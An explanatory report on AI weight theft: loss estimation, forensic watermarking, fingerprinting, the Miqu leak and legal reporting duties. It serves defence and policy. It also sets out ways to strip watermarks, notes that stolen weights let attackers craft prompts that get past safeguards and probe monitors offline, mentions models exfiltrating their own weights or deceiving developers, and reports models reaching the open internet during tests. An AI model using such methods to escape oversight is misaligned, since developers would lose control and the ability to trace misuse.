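- A drive, backup or disk snapshot with readable weights is missing.
- The intruder could reach both an encrypted backup and its key, even if he did so weeks apart.
- Someone outside the company produces a piece of the weights that the investigators can't explain.

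When the developer can't tell how much was stolen, it should assume a total loss. If that assumption is wrong, it will have spent money on precautions and alarmed people unnecessarily. Wrongly assuming that the thief has only an unusable fragment can be much more serious, because nobody then prepares for misuse of the model.

Losses from separate break-ins also add up. A thief who took 13 GB in one intrusion could complete the 62.5 GB copy with four more of the same size, as long as the developer keeps the same weights in service. Investigators therefore need a running total of the data stolen from each model and should expect the thief to come back for the rest.

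### Watermarks in the weights

If a copy later turns up, a forensic watermark can help investigators trace its source. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that differs from copy to copy. If a developer gives each server its own mark and replaces the marks regularly, investigators can use the mark in a stolen file to identify the server and the approximate time of the theft, and so know which logs to search.

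Brown and colleagues tested a mark that holds a 128-bit message. Identifying one of 10,000 servers takes 14 bits, and 32 bits can give the time to the second over more than a century, so the message has plenty of room. They put it into a single weight matrix in three steps:

1. They added check bits to the message, which made a 511-bit code that can survive some reading errors.
2. They spread each bit over many randomly chosen weights by moving some of them slightly up and others slightly down.
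3. They ran one batch of text through the layer to find the direction in which training would push its weights, then adjusted the mark so that it didn't lie in that direction.

The changes can be tiny because the developer adds up so many of them. Brown and colleagues set the size of each change at *6σ/√R*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and *R* is the number of weights selected. If a million weights carry one bit, each moves by only 0.6 per cent of *σ*. To read the bit, the developer reverses the signs of the weights that the pattern moved down, then adds up all the selected weights. The changes contribute 6,000*σ* to the total, while the ordinary differences between weights mostly cancel and leave about 1,000*σ* of noise. Someone who doesn't know the pattern can't tell which signs to reverse, so the changes are lost in the noise.

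Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with the weights and text already loaded. Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. Fewer than 3 per cent of the code's bits were wrong, and the team reports that error correction recovered the entire message.

The actual error rate was probably well below 3 per cent. Only 64 of the 511 bits in their code are check bits, and a code of that type can reliably correct about seven errors, or 1.4 per cent, whereas an error rate of 3 per cent would mean about 15. The weakness is easy to fix, because a 128-bit message leaves room for far more check bits, which would let a code of the same length correct more than 50 errors.

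The test also used very little training. In their compression experiments, Brown and colleagues repaired the smaller model with 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the test. They did not report whether a mark survives both heavy compression and that much repair. It may survive the compression, because rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the secret pattern and should mostly cancel in the sum, but a developer should test this before relying on it.

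### How a thief might remove a mark

Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal of the mark. Adding random noise would be a poor way to remove it, because noise as large as the weights would wreck the layer and only reduce the signal from six times the background to about four. A thief who knew which matrix carried the mark could discard that matrix and train a replacement, so the developer should mark every layer. At 0.1 seconds each, 100 layers of that size would take ten seconds.

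A thief who controls several servers can do better by averaging their copies of the model. The copies differ only in their marks, so averaging ten of them leaves each mark at a tenth of its strength. The developer can recover some of the lost signal by subtracting its own unmarked original from the suspect file, which removes most of the background. The number of copies the thief must average to hide the marks then depends on how much the model is retrained afterwards.

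Shuffling a layer's neurons moves the marked weights to new positions. The developer can undo this by matching the shuffled neurons to those in its original model, much as a thief can undo the moving-target defence.

The secret patterns need as much protection as encryption keys. Anyone who has them can subtract the mark exactly, or put another server's mark into the stolen file to mislead investigators about which server it came from. The developer also has to give its verification server the same mark as the server it is checking. Otherwise the slightly different weights will produce extra mismatches when the verification server re-runs answers, and a thief could hide data among them.

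### Recognising a stolen model from its answers

The developer needs the weight file to read a watermark. If the thief keeps the file private and sells access to the model, the developer can only send questions to the suspect service and study the replies.

Before any theft, a developer can fingerprint its model by training it to give particular odd replies to a few secret prompts. The developer can later send those prompts to a service it suspects of running a stolen copy. Suppose there are ten prompts and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each expected reply. Four or more matches would happen by accident only about twice in 10 billion tests, so the test would still work if retraining removed six of the ten replies.

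The thief can train the odd replies away if he learns what they are, or he can add a filter that refuses strange prompts. The developer also uses up each prompt it reveals in court or in public, so it should keep some in reserve.

General similarity between answers is weaker evidence of weight theft because a distilled model also imitates the original. It could pick up the original's frequent phrases, its factual mistakes and even its tendency to name its maker. It would be unlikely to reproduce the original's reply to a secret prompt that the distiller never sent, so fingerprints based on such prompts are better at separating weight theft from distillation.

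Developers could also adapt a known attack to check whether a suspect service is running their model. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Carlini and others recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface. A developer could recover the suspect model's final layer in the same way and compare it with that of its own model. The method needs more than plain text output, such as token probabilities, which a careful thief would not provide.

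None of these tests can detect a model that a government runs on its own closed network.

### The Miqu leak

The Mistral leak of 2024 is a rare case in which a developer said the leaked copy had a watermark. The model appeared on the message board 4chan as Miqu-1-70B. Users found that it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some speculated that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

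Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, then explained on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Quantising compresses a model by rounding its weights. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

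In the quoted statement, Mensch didn't say that Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer. Mistral may instead have relied on the file's name or format, the small number of companies that had the file, or a confession. Mensch also didn't say whether the mark was in the weights or in the text the model writes. The case shows that a developer was marking copies for customers in early 2024, but it is not evidence that marks survive an attempt to remove them.

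The watermark did not keep the model from spreading either. At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, which anyone with a 100-megabit connection can download in 47 minutes.

### A copy at large

After a leak, the developer cannot make the weights secret again and can only make the copy harder to find, more costly to use or less dangerous.

Takedown requests work best in the first hours, when a file is on one or two hosting sites. They work poorly on file-sharing networks, where every downloader also distributes the file and no central operator can delete it. A request can also confirm that a rumoured leak is real. It may be open to legal challenge, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers trained weights. The developer can ask sites to block the exact file by its hash, but anyone who rounds the weights again creates a file with a different hash.

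Legal action can stop an identifiable company from selling access to the model, and it may deter employees who have something to lose. It has little effect on an anonymous thief or a foreign intelligence service. Trade-secret law offers little help once the file is public, because it protects only information that is still secret. The penalties may also be small compared with the loss. In the Ding case, the court ordered just over $189,000 in restitution, about a thousandth of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra.

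Governments need an early warning, because intelligence agencies can look for the thief in places a company can't. The warning should describe what the model can do without its safeguards and give the upper limit on the loss. Other developers mainly need details of how the intruder got in, since the same group may be inside their networks too. Cloud companies can look for customers running the stolen model, but this is hard once the thief has compressed it. At four bits per parameter, the reference model fits on four graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, so the thief doesn't need to rent a cluster large enough to attract attention.

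The developer still has a copy of the model and can use it to prepare for misuse. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to search widely used programs and report any flaws before the thief exploits them. If the main worry is biological weapons, the developer can warn companies that sell made-to-order DNA about the kinds of requests to expect.

The developer should also protect its own service, because an attacker who has the weights can calculate prompts that get past the model's safeguards, test them in private and then use them against the public version. If the stolen model also monitors the company's AI agents or security alerts, the attacker can work out offline what it fails to detect, so the developer should replace it in those roles first.

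### Duties to report

As of December 2026, a developer may have no duty under the American state laws on frontier AI to report a theft of weights to anyone.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report "critical safety incidents", according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a spy secretly copying a model does not by itself trigger the duty to report.

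The law also requires developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident. There may be an exception when the model steals its own weights, because a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable even without an injury if the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

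New York's law uses the same words about weights but sets a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal bulletin *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

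An earlier version of the New York bill was broader. According to National Law Review's summary, a theft of weights would have counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. Lawmakers replaced that definition in the 2026 amendments.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, so a partial copy also counts.

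| Rules | When a theft of weights is reportable | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | It results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
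| EU code of practice | It is a serious cybersecurity breach, with no injury needed | Five days from becoming aware | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Voluntary, for companies that sign |

New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

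The European report is also the most detailed. The first version has to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best available approximation, the chain of events and the company's response. Investigators need much the same facts to limit the loss. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, including an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company has to fix the harm only "if possible", so it can close the case while the stolen copy is still in use.

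The public may learn little from incident reports, because California and New York both exempt them from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. The first summaries are due from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York.

California may widen its rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations of 18 November include more incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also concludes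 that California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

Even under a wider definition, each deadline would still run from the moment the company discovers the incident, becomes aware of it or has good reason to believe it happened. Suppose a thief hides 5 GB a day in the reference servers' answers and has the 62.5 GB copy after 12.5 days. If the developer finds out six months later, it can still meet every deadline, although the thief has been using the model for more than five months.

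None of the rules specifies how likely a theft must be before a company counts as knowing about it. In the earlier example, a volume alarm alone meant a 9 per cent chance of theft, which hardly supports a reasonable belief. An unexplained read of the weight files raised the chance to 83 per cent, which probably does. Under New York's wording, a company cannot delay its report simply by refusing to reach a conclusion, and the European code covers breaches that a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood". But neither provision helps if the company never recorded the file read, so a developer with poor logs may have less to report than one with good logs.

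Even a company that searches hard can learn of an incident very late. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had reached the open internet during security tests, and examined 9.2 million of them more closely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found four cases, including one from January 2026 that it did not discover until August. No weights were stolen, but if a theft were found that late, a 15-day reporting deadline counted from discovery would expire about seven months after the theft.
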